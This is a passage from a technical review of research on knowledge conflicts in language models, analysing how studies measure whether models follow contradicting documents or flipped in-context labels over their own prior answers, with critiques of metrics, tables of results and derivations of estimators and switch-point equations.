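For the three models with available token probabilities, Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability of the answer the model gave without the document. In each domain, they then fitted a straight line relating that probability to how often the model followed the document. The slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45. When the probability of the model's own answer rises by ten percentage points, a slope of −0.45 means the model follows the document 4.5 points less often, compared with 1 point less often for a slope of −0.1.

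News questions had some of the flatter lines, and a simple explanation is that the models knew few of the answers. The articles dated from March 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of these questions correctly without a document. Its unaided answers were mostly guesses, and being somewhat more confident in a guess may not make a model much more likely to keep it when a document contradicts it.

Confidence in this sense is also a poor measure of knowledge. Llama-3 gave its unaided answers an average probability of 0.73, but only 22.8% of them were right. A sweep over confidence therefore measures how strongly the model favors an answer, whether or not that answer is true.

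The probabilities still help to decide which source to trust. Wu and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers with and without the document, ranked the probability of each against those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer that ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept its own wrong answer more often when the document was right. The reported rate of this error rose from 2.1% to 8.5%, or from about 4% to about 17% after undoing the same halving as before.

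The point at which a model switches from the document to its own answer can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a strict prompt that told it to use only the document, and a loose one that asked it to use reasonable judgment based on what it knew. Under the loose prompt, the model followed the document less often, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

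### Swapped names and fluent passages

A longer-running dispute concerns the text around the false answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany. Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too heavily on memory. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reported that models readily accept a contradicting document if it is coherent.

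The first result is less extreme than its reputation. Longpre and colleagues used T5, a model they had fine-tuned on questions and answers. Their main measure, the memorization ratio, is

*M* = *p*(original) / (*p*(original) + *p*(substitute)),

where the two terms are the shares of answers that match the original and the substitute. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Even on the training questions, the model gave the substitute more than twice as often as the original. Much of its resistance concerned answers that fine-tuning had drilled into it.

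The 1.5% is hard to interpret because the model may have had no stored answer to some of the questions. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that it had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, which it could do by copying. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) identifies the same weakness in memorization ratios below 0.2, which can come from a model that has stored the answer but follows the context, or from one that never stored it.

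The model also answered from memory more often when Longpre and colleagues trained it on less relevant passages, which less often contained the answer. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found a similar effect in Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that can combine many passages. After they replaced the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it, the memorization ratio was 14.1% when the system was trained and tested with one passage, and 3.6% with 100.

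When Chen and colleagues tested the system trained on 100 passages with just one, its ratio was still only 1.5%, so the number of passages at test time can't explain the low ratio. This counts against Jeripity Venkata's explanation, which is roughly that the hundred passages outweighed the system's memory. The system had probably learned in training that it could usually copy the answer from the text, which contained the right answer for 88.7% of questions with 100 passages, against 48.5% with one.

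Xie and colleagues used the same models and questions to compare passages in which the answer had been swapped for a false one with new passages that ChatGPT wrote around each false answer. Given swapped passages, the models tended to keep their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. One swapped passage called London the capital of the USA but still placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The newly written passages were more fluent. With two of them and no other passages, the memorization ratio, or how often a model kept its own answer over the false one, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

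Because the models stayed the same, the difference must come from the text, but fluency may not be the only cause. The new passage that made Néma the capital of France also removed the clues to the old answer and added support for the new one, citing an official government website and placing a royal palace in the town. A cleaner test would compare a swapped passage with a fluent one that offered the same amount of support.

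In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested obviously nonsensical swaps by replacing a number or date with a name. On questions similar to the training set, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. This agrees with the resistance to extreme values in ClashEval, but the swaps also made the text ungrammatical. Human raters found only 16% of these passages fluent, compared with 84% of passages with a replacement of the same type.

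Jeripity Venkata reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the earlier study and followed it about 96% of the time in the later one. The first figure looks like a mistake, because Chen and colleagues restate the earlier result as 17% original answers and 47% substitute answers, which would make 47% the share that followed the altered passage. The remaining gap between the studies has at least two sources, the quality of the text and the way the experimenters trained the earlier models.

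### One sentence in three situations

In a May 2026 preprint, Jeripity Venkata argues that such disagreements arise because experimenters test three different situations. The model may get only a contradicting document, it may have already stated its own answer, or the prompt may tell it which source to use. The preprint tests five models on facts from PopQA, a set of questions about people, films, books and similar subjects. The contradiction is always a single sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film.

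The first two conditions use 450 questions and the third uses 100. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the sentence, except in the last column, which gives accuracy without the sentence. For Llama and DeepSeek, the first column averages three groups of questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge | Correct without the sentence |
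|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 | 39.6 |

Stating an answer first made Claude and GPT-5.5 noticeably less likely to follow the sentence, but hardly affected Gemini. Reminding the models of their answer within a single message had less effect on Claude and GPT-5.5, which then followed the sentence 94.2% and 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the larger drop to the conversation's structure, in which the model's answer appears as its own earlier turn. But the second user message also said that a new source disagreed, unlike the lone-sentence prompt and the single-message reminder, so the drop could come from the earlier answer, the announcement or both.

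The effect was strongest for well-known subjects. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. After stating its own answer, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 94.6% of the time in the least popular group and 71.0% in the most popular. The preprint's safety discussion assigns the 94.6% to the best-known facts, but its results table contradicts this. With the sentence alone, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it at rates too close to 100% for a difference in prior strength to show.

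The explicit instruction made the largest difference. All five models followed the sentence 100% of the time when told to use only the document, but only 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. The second prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so the instruction alone may not explain the lower rates.

The range of 6% to 71% also appears to exclude answers that matched neither source. The rates for the three popularity groups imply that Gemini followed the sentence on 6 of the 100 questions. Its overall rate of 11.8% is 6 out of 51, which would exclude 49 answers. The same arithmetic works for the other four models. Across all 100 answers, the range would be 5% to 63%.

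### Implausible sentences and unknown answers

Jeripity Venkata reports that plausibility was a confound, because the procedure drew each false answer at random from the same category as the true one, which made some contradictions absurd. One sentence made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another gave the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, a director who had died decades earlier.

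Jeripity Venkata found these cases while investigating why Llama, unlike the other models, followed even a lone sentence less often for popular subjects (72.0%) than for obscure ones (94.7%). Most of the 60 sentences that Llama resisted concerned facts it knew, and a minority were impossible given the dates involved. With all 60 questions removed, popularity still predicted resistance in the conversational test, but less than half as strongly (Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.34 to 0.16).

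Removing them only partly solves the problem. It also discards genuine resistance, which probably makes the popularity effect look too weak, and it leaves in any absurd sentence that Llama accepted. Popularity may also increase both the strength of the prior and the apparent absurdity of the contradiction, because a model has more information about a famous person with which to detect that a sentence can't be true. Rating every false answer for plausibility beforehand, and matching the ratings across the popularity groups, would separate these two effects.

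A larger problem for the headline rates is that the analysis keeps questions the model answered wrongly without the sentence. These make up 171 of the 450 questions for GPT-5.5, 216 for Claude and 272 for DeepSeek. A wrong answer can reflect a firm prior or a guess, and the procedure doesn't test whether the answer is stable, so it can't distinguish the two. The 98% to 99% rates therefore don't measure how often a single sentence overrides knowledge.

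Part of the popularity effect may reflect whether the models knew the facts. With the single-message reminder, Llama followed the sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Claude's rates were 95.4% and 93.2%, and GPT-5.5's were both about 98%, so ignorance doesn't explain why those two models followed the sentence so often in that condition. Their rates fell in the conversational test, but the preprint doesn't split those results by correctness, and Jeripity Venkata lists it among the variables left uncontrolled there.

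Other experiments draw the line in different places:

| Experiment | Questions kept | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Those the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage | The model may have copied the answer without knowing it |
| Xie and colleagues | Right and wrong answers, but no "unknown" or unstable ones | The prior is firm but may be false |
| Wu and colleagues | All, with separate rates for a correct model and a correct document | One rate covers only correct priors, which may still be weak |
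| Jeripity Venkata | All, including wrong answers | Guesses count alongside firm priors |
| *Task Matters* | Those answered consistently across rewordings, with the alternative rejected | The set leaves out weak priors |

Xie and colleagues checked whether a model's answers were stable by having it write a passage supporting its own answer, then showing it that passage and asking again. ChatGPT changed its answer on 4.7% of the PopQA questions, and Vicuna-33B, a smaller model, did so on 16.6%. If a model changes its answer after reading its own argument for it, there is little prior to test on that question.

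### The same contradiction in different tasks

*Task Matters* uses longer passages and varies how plausibly they contradict what the model believes. One question asks about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model believes that a rolling boulder made them, a passage attributing them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an implausible one. The experiment uses the same conflict in tasks that require the document, the model's own knowledge, or both.

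When the task required GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. The two contradictions were equally direct, so contradiction alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell further with the plausible passage.

When the task called for using only the document, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. Jeripity Venkata found 100% under a similar instruction, but that task only involved repeating a name from a single sentence, which is close to copying, whereas *Task Matters* had models explain their reasoning and then choose among four options. In a separate task that only required extracting a sentence from the passage, conflict had little effect.

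The experiment also compared adding an explanation to the contradicting passage with repeating the passage to about the same length. Both made models better at answering from the document. When the task called for the models' own knowledge, the explanation drew them away from it more than repetition did. The effect of lengthening the contradicting text therefore depends on what is added, even when the false answer stays the same.

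### How many documents it takes

Xie and colleagues varied the mix of passages supporting and contradicting the model's own answer. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, which here is the percentage of answers that matched the model's own, out of those that matched either its own or the contradicting answer. The first figure in each heading is the number of supporting passages, and the second is the number of contradicting ones.

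| Model | 0 : 2 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 1 | 2 : 2 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 96.0 |

When given two contradicting passages, GPT-4 almost always followed them. Adding one supporting passage made it split evenly between the two answers. ChatGPT's results with one passage on each side differ by 20 points from its results with two on each side, so the share of contradicting passages doesn't fully describe the conflict. However, some of the added passages came from Wikipedia rather than being written by ChatGPT, so the quality of the text may have changed along with the number of passages.

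The order of the passages can matter as much as their number. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% of the time when the contradicting passage came first. GPT-4 kept its own answer between 61% and 63% of the time, whatever the order. Experimenters who add contradicting documents should therefore randomise their positions.

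*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested how many opposing documents it takes to change a model's answer to a contested yes-or-no question, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade added documents against the model's initial answer until the answer changed, up to a maximum of ten. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other. Across four models, the average number needed ranged from 1.27 to 1.52 for distinct documents and from 1.67 to 2.24 for paraphrases.

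Those averages include only questions on which the answer changed. Distinct documents changed the answer on 63% to 68% of questions, so about a third never reached a switch point. Paraphrases changed more answers, 70% to 77%. They had less effect than distinct documents at first but more as they accumulated, and the late changes raised their average.

Naphade interprets this as susceptibility to repetition, but it may also reflect a shortage of distinct documents. The dataset averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, and sometimes has only one, while a program can paraphrase one document as often as the test requires. If distinct documents ran out before the limit of ten, the comparison favoured paraphrases.

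The low counts also reflect weak priors. The average entropy of the models' initial answers was between 0.76 and 0.85 bits, where 1 bit means an even split between yes and no. An entropy of 0.81 corresponds to odds of three to one. One or two documents can easily overturn a preference that weak, but the low counts don't establish how many it would take to overturn a factual answer to which the model assigns a probability near 1.

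Extra documents that don't repeat the false answer can make a model less likely to abandon a correct one. In ClashEval, adding four documents chosen for similarity to the question cut the rate at which GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer from 58.2% to 38.3%. Claude Opus's rate fell only from 28.7% to 23.7%, and the rate at which it followed correct documents when it had been wrong also dropped, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

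### Facts that change

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the edit histories of Wikidata and Wikipedia to sort facts into those with one settled answer, those that change over time and those in dispute. Documents changed the answers of three models with about seven billion parameters most easily on the settled facts. This is the reverse of what we would expect if confident answers were harder to displace, because the facts on which the training data disagrees should then be easier to displace. The models' uncertainty, measured by how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, did not reliably predict how far a document would shift their answers.

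Jeripity Venkata tested edit frequency on PopQA and found that it predicted nothing once the analysis included page views. But most of those facts concern finished works such as films and books, and an edit to a film's record rarely means its director has changed. The count also covered all edits to a subject, including those unrelated to the fact being tested.

The way persuasion is measured may explain part of this surprising result. Marjanović and colleagues measured it partly by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the document, which is larger when the document changes the distribution more. If a document raises the probability of its answer to 0.99 from 0.01 for a settled fact and from 0.40 for a disputed one, the model follows the document equally often in both cases, but the settled fact gets the higher persuasion score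 because its probabilities moved further. Reporting the final probability of the document's answer alongside the shift would show whether the model is really harder to correct on changing facts or just starts closer to the document's answer.

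## Scoring which source the model followed

GPT-J labelled 49.4% of film reviews correctly after sixteen examples with flipped labels. On a two-class task, several behaviours could produce a score near 50%. The model may be guessing or, if the test has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, answering "negative" every time. It may follow the examples on some reviews, perhaps the short ones, and its training on the rest. Or the two influences may be almost equal on every review, so that small changes in the prompt decide each answer.

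Measurements other than overall accuracy can separate these cases. A model that always prints "negative" gets every negative review right and every positive one wrong, so the experimenter can detect it by computing accuracy for each class. To find out whether the model treats some reviews differently from others, the experimenter can ask about each review five times with different examples. All five answers would agree on only about 6% of reviews if each answer were a coin toss, but on nearly all reviews if the model reliably flips the labels of some and not others. The paired prompts described earlier, which split the log-odds into *R* and *P*, distinguish a model that is guessing from one in which two strong influences cancel out.

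### Prior, context or neither

A better score records which source each answer matches. An answer counts as "context" if the prompt supports it, "prior" if the model gives it without the conflicting material, and "neither" otherwise. Longpre and colleagues used the same three outcomes for their altered passages and called them "substitute", "original" and "other".

The score is meaningful only for items on which the prior and the context disagree. As with the Navigate puzzles, a flipped label contradicts the model only where its ordinary answer was right, which can rule out most of a dataset. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could tell if pairs of questions from the QQP dataset meant the same thing. Without examples, 40.6% of its usable answers were right. Flipped labels would have matched the other 59.4%. Eight flipped examples raised its accuracy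 to 71.6%, so they seem to have helped it with the task itself, perhaps by showing what kind of comparison the labels referred to.

The results should also include the "neither" answers, because the memorization ratio leaves them out. The ratio is 25% for a model that gives 60 context answers, 20 prior answers and 20 that match neither. It is also 25% for a model that gives 15, 5 and 80, even though that model mostly gives neither answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the share of "unknown" answers alongside the memorization ratio, which avoids part of this problem.

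Answers that match neither source may indicate that the conflict disrupted the model's behavior. Longpre and colleagues compared the model's confidence before and after they altered each passage. On questions from the training set, the model was more confident before the change in 87.1% of the cases where it then gave an answer matching neither source, and in 63.3% of the cases where it kept the original answer.

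When it isn't clear what a "neither" answer means, an experimenter can calculate the result twice, first counting all such answers as following the prior and then counting them all as following the context. For the model with 60% context answers, 20% prior answers and 20% "neither" answers, this gives a context-following rate between 60% and 80%. Jeripity Venkata ran this check on the conversational test and still found that models resist contradictions more often when the subject is popular.

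Sorting free text into three outcomes is harder than sorting labels. Jeripity Venkata's program searched each response for the two answers using only words of at least six characters, so a response that gave only "Nolan" would not match Christopher Nolan. A response can also name both answers, for instance to reject one. Xie and colleagues avoided these problems by having the model choose between its own answer, the contradicting answer and "Uncertain".

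Some experiments exclude the third outcome, an answer that matches neither source. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) compares the average log probability per token of the context's answer with that of the answer the model gives without the context, and records the higher one as the model's choice. Qwen3-8B assigned the context's answer the higher value on 88% of the items from one set of altered passages. When the experimenters scrambled part of the model's internal activity in four of its layers, the figure fell to 37%. This forced choice counts the other 63% as following the prior, even if the disrupted model would have written something unrelated to both answers.

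### Estimating the share of flipped answers

Many studies publish only accuracies, but on a two-class task two accuracies are enough to estimate *w*, the share of items on which flipping the examples' labels reverses the model's answer. These are *a*₀, the accuracy with correctly labelled examples, and *a*₁, the accuracy when every example's label is flipped, both scored against the true labels.

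The model can be right under flipped examples in two ways. It may have been right before and kept its answer, or it may have been wrong before and reversed it. If reversals are equally common among its right and wrong answers, then

*a*₁ = (1 − *w*)*a*₀ + *w*(1 − *a*₀) = *a*₀ − *w*(2*a*₀ − 1),

and solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*a*₀ − *a*₁) / (2*a*₀ − 1).

Wei and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a model with 80% accuracy under correct labels should fall to 20% if it reverses every answer. The formula then gives *w* = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1. One model they tested, text-davinci-002, averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones, so *w* is about 0.84. This is higher than the 77.5% of answers that matched the flipped labels because reversing a wrong answer makes it correct, so it no longer matches the flipped label.

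The assumption that reversals are unrelated to errors is probably false. Models tend to make mistakes on items they are unsure about, and a few flipped examples can easily change an unsure answer. In that case the true share of reversals is higher than *w*. The two accuracies still bound this share. It is lowest, at *a*₀ − *a*₁, if the model keeps all its mistakes. It is highest, at 2 − *a*₀ − *a*₁, if the model reverses all of them, provided the two accuracies add up to at least 1.

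The formula also becomes unreliable as *a*₀ approaches one half. With 100 test items, the standard error of *a*₁ is about 0.05 when *a*₁ is near 0.5. Dividing by 2*a*₀ − 1 turns this into a standard error in *w* of about 0.06 when *a*₀ is 0.925 and about 0.25 when *a*₀ is 0.6. If *a*₀ is below one half, the formula can give a negative share.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the same algebra to estimate the true frequency of a medical condition from the results of an imperfect test. Here, the condition is a reversed answer, the test is whether the answer matches the flipped label, and the model's ordinary mistakes are the test's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator for experiments in which one language model grades another's answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for it.

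*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the problems a small denominator can cause and recommends estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. It also warns against using one model's error rates to correct another's score. In a test on biology questions, doing so made the better of two models look worse, with apparent confidence. Estimating *w* therefore requires measuring *a*₀ separately for every model and every number of examples.

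### An override rate that could only be zero

The definition of the override rate in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* explains how the rate could be 0.0% while flipped examples cut accuracy so sharply:

override rate = *P*(answer = true label **and** answer = flipped label).

The flipped label always differs from the true one, so no single answer can match both. Any model would therefore score zero, whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly, ignored them or answered at random. Because this result was certain before the experiment began, observing it in 320 combinations of model, task and random draw adds no evidence.

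The study's introduction describes the same rate as counting answers that are correct under the inverted mapping. The results also report that quantity, under the name "prompt alignment", and it is far from zero. The next table gives the figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples. Its last two columns apply the formula for *w* and the limits above to the two-class tasks.

| Dataset (classes) | Accuracy, correct examples | Flipped examples: true label | Flipped examples: flipped label | Neither | *w* | Possible range |
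|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (2) | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.45–0.60 |
| IMDB, film reviews (2) | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.45–0.58 |
| ETHOS, hate speech (2) | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.13–0.80 |
| MRPC, paraphrases (2) | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.20–0.91 |
| QQP, duplicate questions (2) | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.07–0.50 |
| MNLI, whether one text implies another (3) | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 | – | – |
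| SNLI, whether one text implies another (3) | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 | – | – |
| AG News, news topics (4) | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 | – | – |

On every two-class task, the percentages of answers matching the true label and the flipped label add up to 100% because the study excluded unusable outputs. On SST-2, Llama reversed about half of its answers. For the other seven models, the same calculation gives a *w* on SST-2 ranging from 0.11 for Gemma-3-4B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning.

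The effect also had not levelled off by eight examples. For the instruction-tuned Llama on SST-2, *w* was about 0.07 with one example, 0.19 with two, 0.28 with four and 0.53 with eight. The data show only that eight examples didn't make any of these models flip all their labels, which is weaker than the subtitle's claim that small models "cannot flip their labels". The averages also can't show whether Llama flipped the labels of the same half of the reviews each time.

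The prompts also favoured the ordinary labels. Each began by asking for the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG, which in ordinary English means a review calling a film dull should get NEG. To follow the flipped examples, the model had to go against both that request and its training.

On the tasks with more classes, some "neither" answers are probably mistakes the model would have made anyway. If Llama always either kept its ordinary answer or swapped it the way the examples did, its answer would match neither source only when its ordinary answer was wrong. With correct examples, it was wrong on 22.4% of MNLI items and 25.2% of SNLI items, more than enough to account for the "neither" answers there. On AG News, it was wrong on only 14.4%, so "neither" answers on at least another 21% or so of items must have a different cause. The flipped examples relabelled world news as sports, sports as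 business, business as technology and technology as world news. From eight random examples, about two per topic, Llama may have learned that the usual labels were wrong but not which labels replaced them.

The formula does not work for some of the other results. Llama-3.2-3B scored 42.9% on MRPC with eight correct examples and 34.8% with eight flipped ones, which would make *w* about −0.57. With one example, it scored 33.6% when the label was correct and 33.5% when the label was flipped, as we would expect if the model gave nearly every pair the same label.

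### Could the model have learned the rule?

Unrelated labels serve as a control. A model that keeps giving ordinary labels has shown a preference for its prior only if it can learn unrelated labels from the same examples.

| | Learns the unrelated labels | Doesn't learn them |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows flipped labels** | The examples outweigh the prior | The unrelated labels may be unusually hard to learn |
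| **Keeps ordinary labels** | The prior outweighs the examples | The result doesn't show a preference |

Wei and colleagues found that two Google models, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, scored near guessing on RTE when the labels were "foo" and "bar". If either model had kept the ordinary labels when the examples' labels were flipped, that would not have shown that it preferred them, since it may have learned little from the examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* has no control with unrelated labels, so we can't tell whether Gemma-3-4B changed few of its SST-2 answers because of a strong prior or because it learned little from eight examples.

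Control labels have to be chosen carefully. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that models tend to associate even the digit "0" with "negative". They therefore randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt, so that "0" stood for positive reviews as often as for negative ones. Models also learned numbers and letters more easily than symbols such as "@" and "#", so a poor choice of label can make a model look less able than it is.

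Pan and colleagues also removed all description of the task from the prompts with abstract labels. To control for this, the flipped prompts should omit the description too. Otherwise the model is told to judge sentiment in the flipped condition but has to infer the task from the examples in the abstract one.

*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) objects that success with "foo" and "bar" may not involve learning a new task. A model could judge the sentiment as usual, find an example with the same sentiment and copy its label. This possibility weakens the claim that models learn new rules from examples, but it hardly affects the control, because the same procedure would produce the right answers under flipped labels. If a model uses the procedure for "foo" but not for a flipped "positive", it still shows the influence of its prior.

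### Chosen answers and probabilities

Kossen and colleagues used probabilities taken directly from the label words to detect changes that accuracy did not show. They did not test the method on freely written answers.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that, in models trained to hold conversations, the option letter with the highest probability as the first token often differed from the option chosen in the written answer. This was partly because many answers began with a word such as "Sure" or with a refusal. Telling the models to start with the letter did not solve the problem.

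Scoring a model by its first-token probabilities instead of its written answers can change a study's conclusion. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by first-token probabilities and 50.8% by written answers. Mistral-7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%, respectively. The first-token scores alone would have made Gemma seem far weaker than Mistral.

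*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that the first token can be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. For example, a response that begins "A possible answer could be C" starts with the letter A. Output prefilling is meant to fix this by supplying the opening words of the answer, so that the option letter comes next.

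Log-odds can also hide the third outcome. They are about 1.4 whether the context's answer and the prior's answer have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 or of 0.004 and 0.001, but in the second case the model will almost certainly give neither answer. Reporting the combined probability of the two answers alongside the log-odds distinguishes these cases.

Written answers have a similar problem when a program can't match them to a label. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* excluded these answers from its accuracy figures. Without examples, they made up 12.2% of Llama's answers on IMDB, and 92.4% of the remaining answers were right. Llama's accuracy over all the reviews could therefore be between 81.1% and 93.3%, depending on how many of the excluded answers would have been right. The study doesn't report how many answers it excluded for prompts with flipped examples. If conflict made unusable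 answers more common, the accuracies before and after flipping would cover different reviews.

### Correcting for a favoured label

A model can also favour one label word regardless of the input, because the word is common or appeared last in the prompt. *Beyond Performance* (2024) treats this label bias as a quantity to report separately from accuracy. In a conflict test, label bias can make a model that follows the examples appear to follow neither source consistently.

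Suppose that after several examples with flipped labels, the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" are +1.5 for a review of a dull film and +0.5 for a review of a warm one. The model outputs "positive" for both and scores 50%. Suppose also that the log-odds are +1.0 when the review is replaced with "N/A". This is the model's baseline preference for the word "positive". Subtracting it leaves +0.5 for the dull film and −0.5 for the warm one, so the model has learned the flipped rule despite scoring 50%.

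This method is called contextual calibration. A meaningless input such as "N/A" may favor one label, so *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces it with random words from the dataset and averages over many draws. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that meaningless inputs can give poor estimates on tasks with several sentences, so it uses the average over real test items instead. That average works here only if the batch contains similar numbers of each class. In a batch made up mostly of dull films, it would remove part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

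A simpler check is to use a balanced set of test items. The log-odds of the context's answer against the prior's are +1.5 for the dull film and −0.5 for the warm one. A preference for "positive" raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out in their average, +0.5, but it can still affect accuracy.

Calibration can balance a model's predicted labels without making them correct. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models that produce text by filling in blanks and often settle on a single label. It counts a case as repaired if calibration brings the share of "positive" answers to between 20% and 80%. A model that guesses or labels every review incorrectly would also meet this criterion.

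*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that most calibration methods correct only such overall preferences, and proposes a method, trained on labelled data, to correct predictions that point in the wrong direction. This is useful in applications, where the user wants correct labels. In a conflict test, however, training the method on the true labels could turn the flipped answers back into ordinary ones and erase the effect under study.

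## Fitting a curve and locating the switch point

A sweep gives a log-odds reading at each level of conflict, and the switch point usually falls between two levels. Drawing a straight line between the two nearest readings gives a rough estimate of the switch point. Fitting a curve to all the readings gives a more stable estimate and also separates the strength of the prior from the effect of each example. The reliability of that separation depends on the curve's equation, and the usual starting point for the equation is Bayes' rule.

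### Adding up the evidence

Take two rules for labelling film reviews, the ordinary one and the flipped one. To get the odds between them after some examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds beforehand by how much more probable the examples are under one rule than under the other. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + evidence.

Let *b* be the prior log-odds of the flipped rule against the ordinary one. At *b* = −4, the flipped rule has a prior probability of about 0.018.

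The evidence term needs an assumption about mistakes. If labels were never wrong, a single flipped label would rule out the ordinary rule for good, and a prompt with both kinds of label would be impossible under either rule. So let each label be wrong with probability *e*. A flipped label then has probability 1 − *e* under the flipped rule and *e* under the ordinary one, which adds *L* = ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) to the log-odds. A correct label subtracts the same amount. With *N* examples, of which a share *f* have flipped labels, there are *Nf* additions and *N*(1 − *f*) subtractions, so

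log-odds = *b* + *N*·*L*·(2*f* − 1).

Setting this to zero gives the switch share for a negative *b*:

*f*\* = 1/2 + |*b*| / (2·*N*·*L*).

Suppose that *b* = −4 and *e* = 0.2, which makes *L* about 1.39.

| Examples in the prompt | Switch share *f*\* | Flipped labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | No switch possible |
| 8 | 0.68 | 6 |
| 32 | 0.55 | 18 |
| 128 | 0.51 | 66 |

With two examples the formula asks for more than 100% flipped labels. Even if both are flipped, the log-odds only reach −1.2.

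The prior and the effect of each label are the same in every row, so a switch share can't be interpreted without *N*. Two teams could test the same model with different values of *N* and report that it switches at 68% and 55% flipped labels. Under this equation, the surplus of flipped labels over correct ones at the switch point stays constant at |*b*|/*L*, here about 2.9. An experimenter can check this by running the sweep at two prompt lengths and plotting both curves against the surplus. If the equation holds, the curves will coincide.

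The belief about the rule differs from the probability of the answer. A reasoner who is certain of the flipped rule but expects a fifth of all labels to be wrong gives the flipped answer a probability of only 0.8. The log-odds between the answers then level off at *L* instead of continuing to rise, but they still cross zero in the same place. A curve that flattens below certainty can therefore still contain a valid switch. Expected label noise would not by itself explain why the models that Kossen and colleagues tested were less certain under flipped labels than under correct ones, because it would limit certainty equally in both cases.

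### Evidence that grows more slowly than the prompt

This equation counts the hundredth example as heavily as the first. Bigelow and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the evidence from *N* examples that all contradict the prior grows as a power of *N*:

log-odds = *b* + *γ*·*N*^(1−*α*).

The constant *γ* sets how much the examples count, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later ones lose force. The log-odds reach zero at

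*N*\* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

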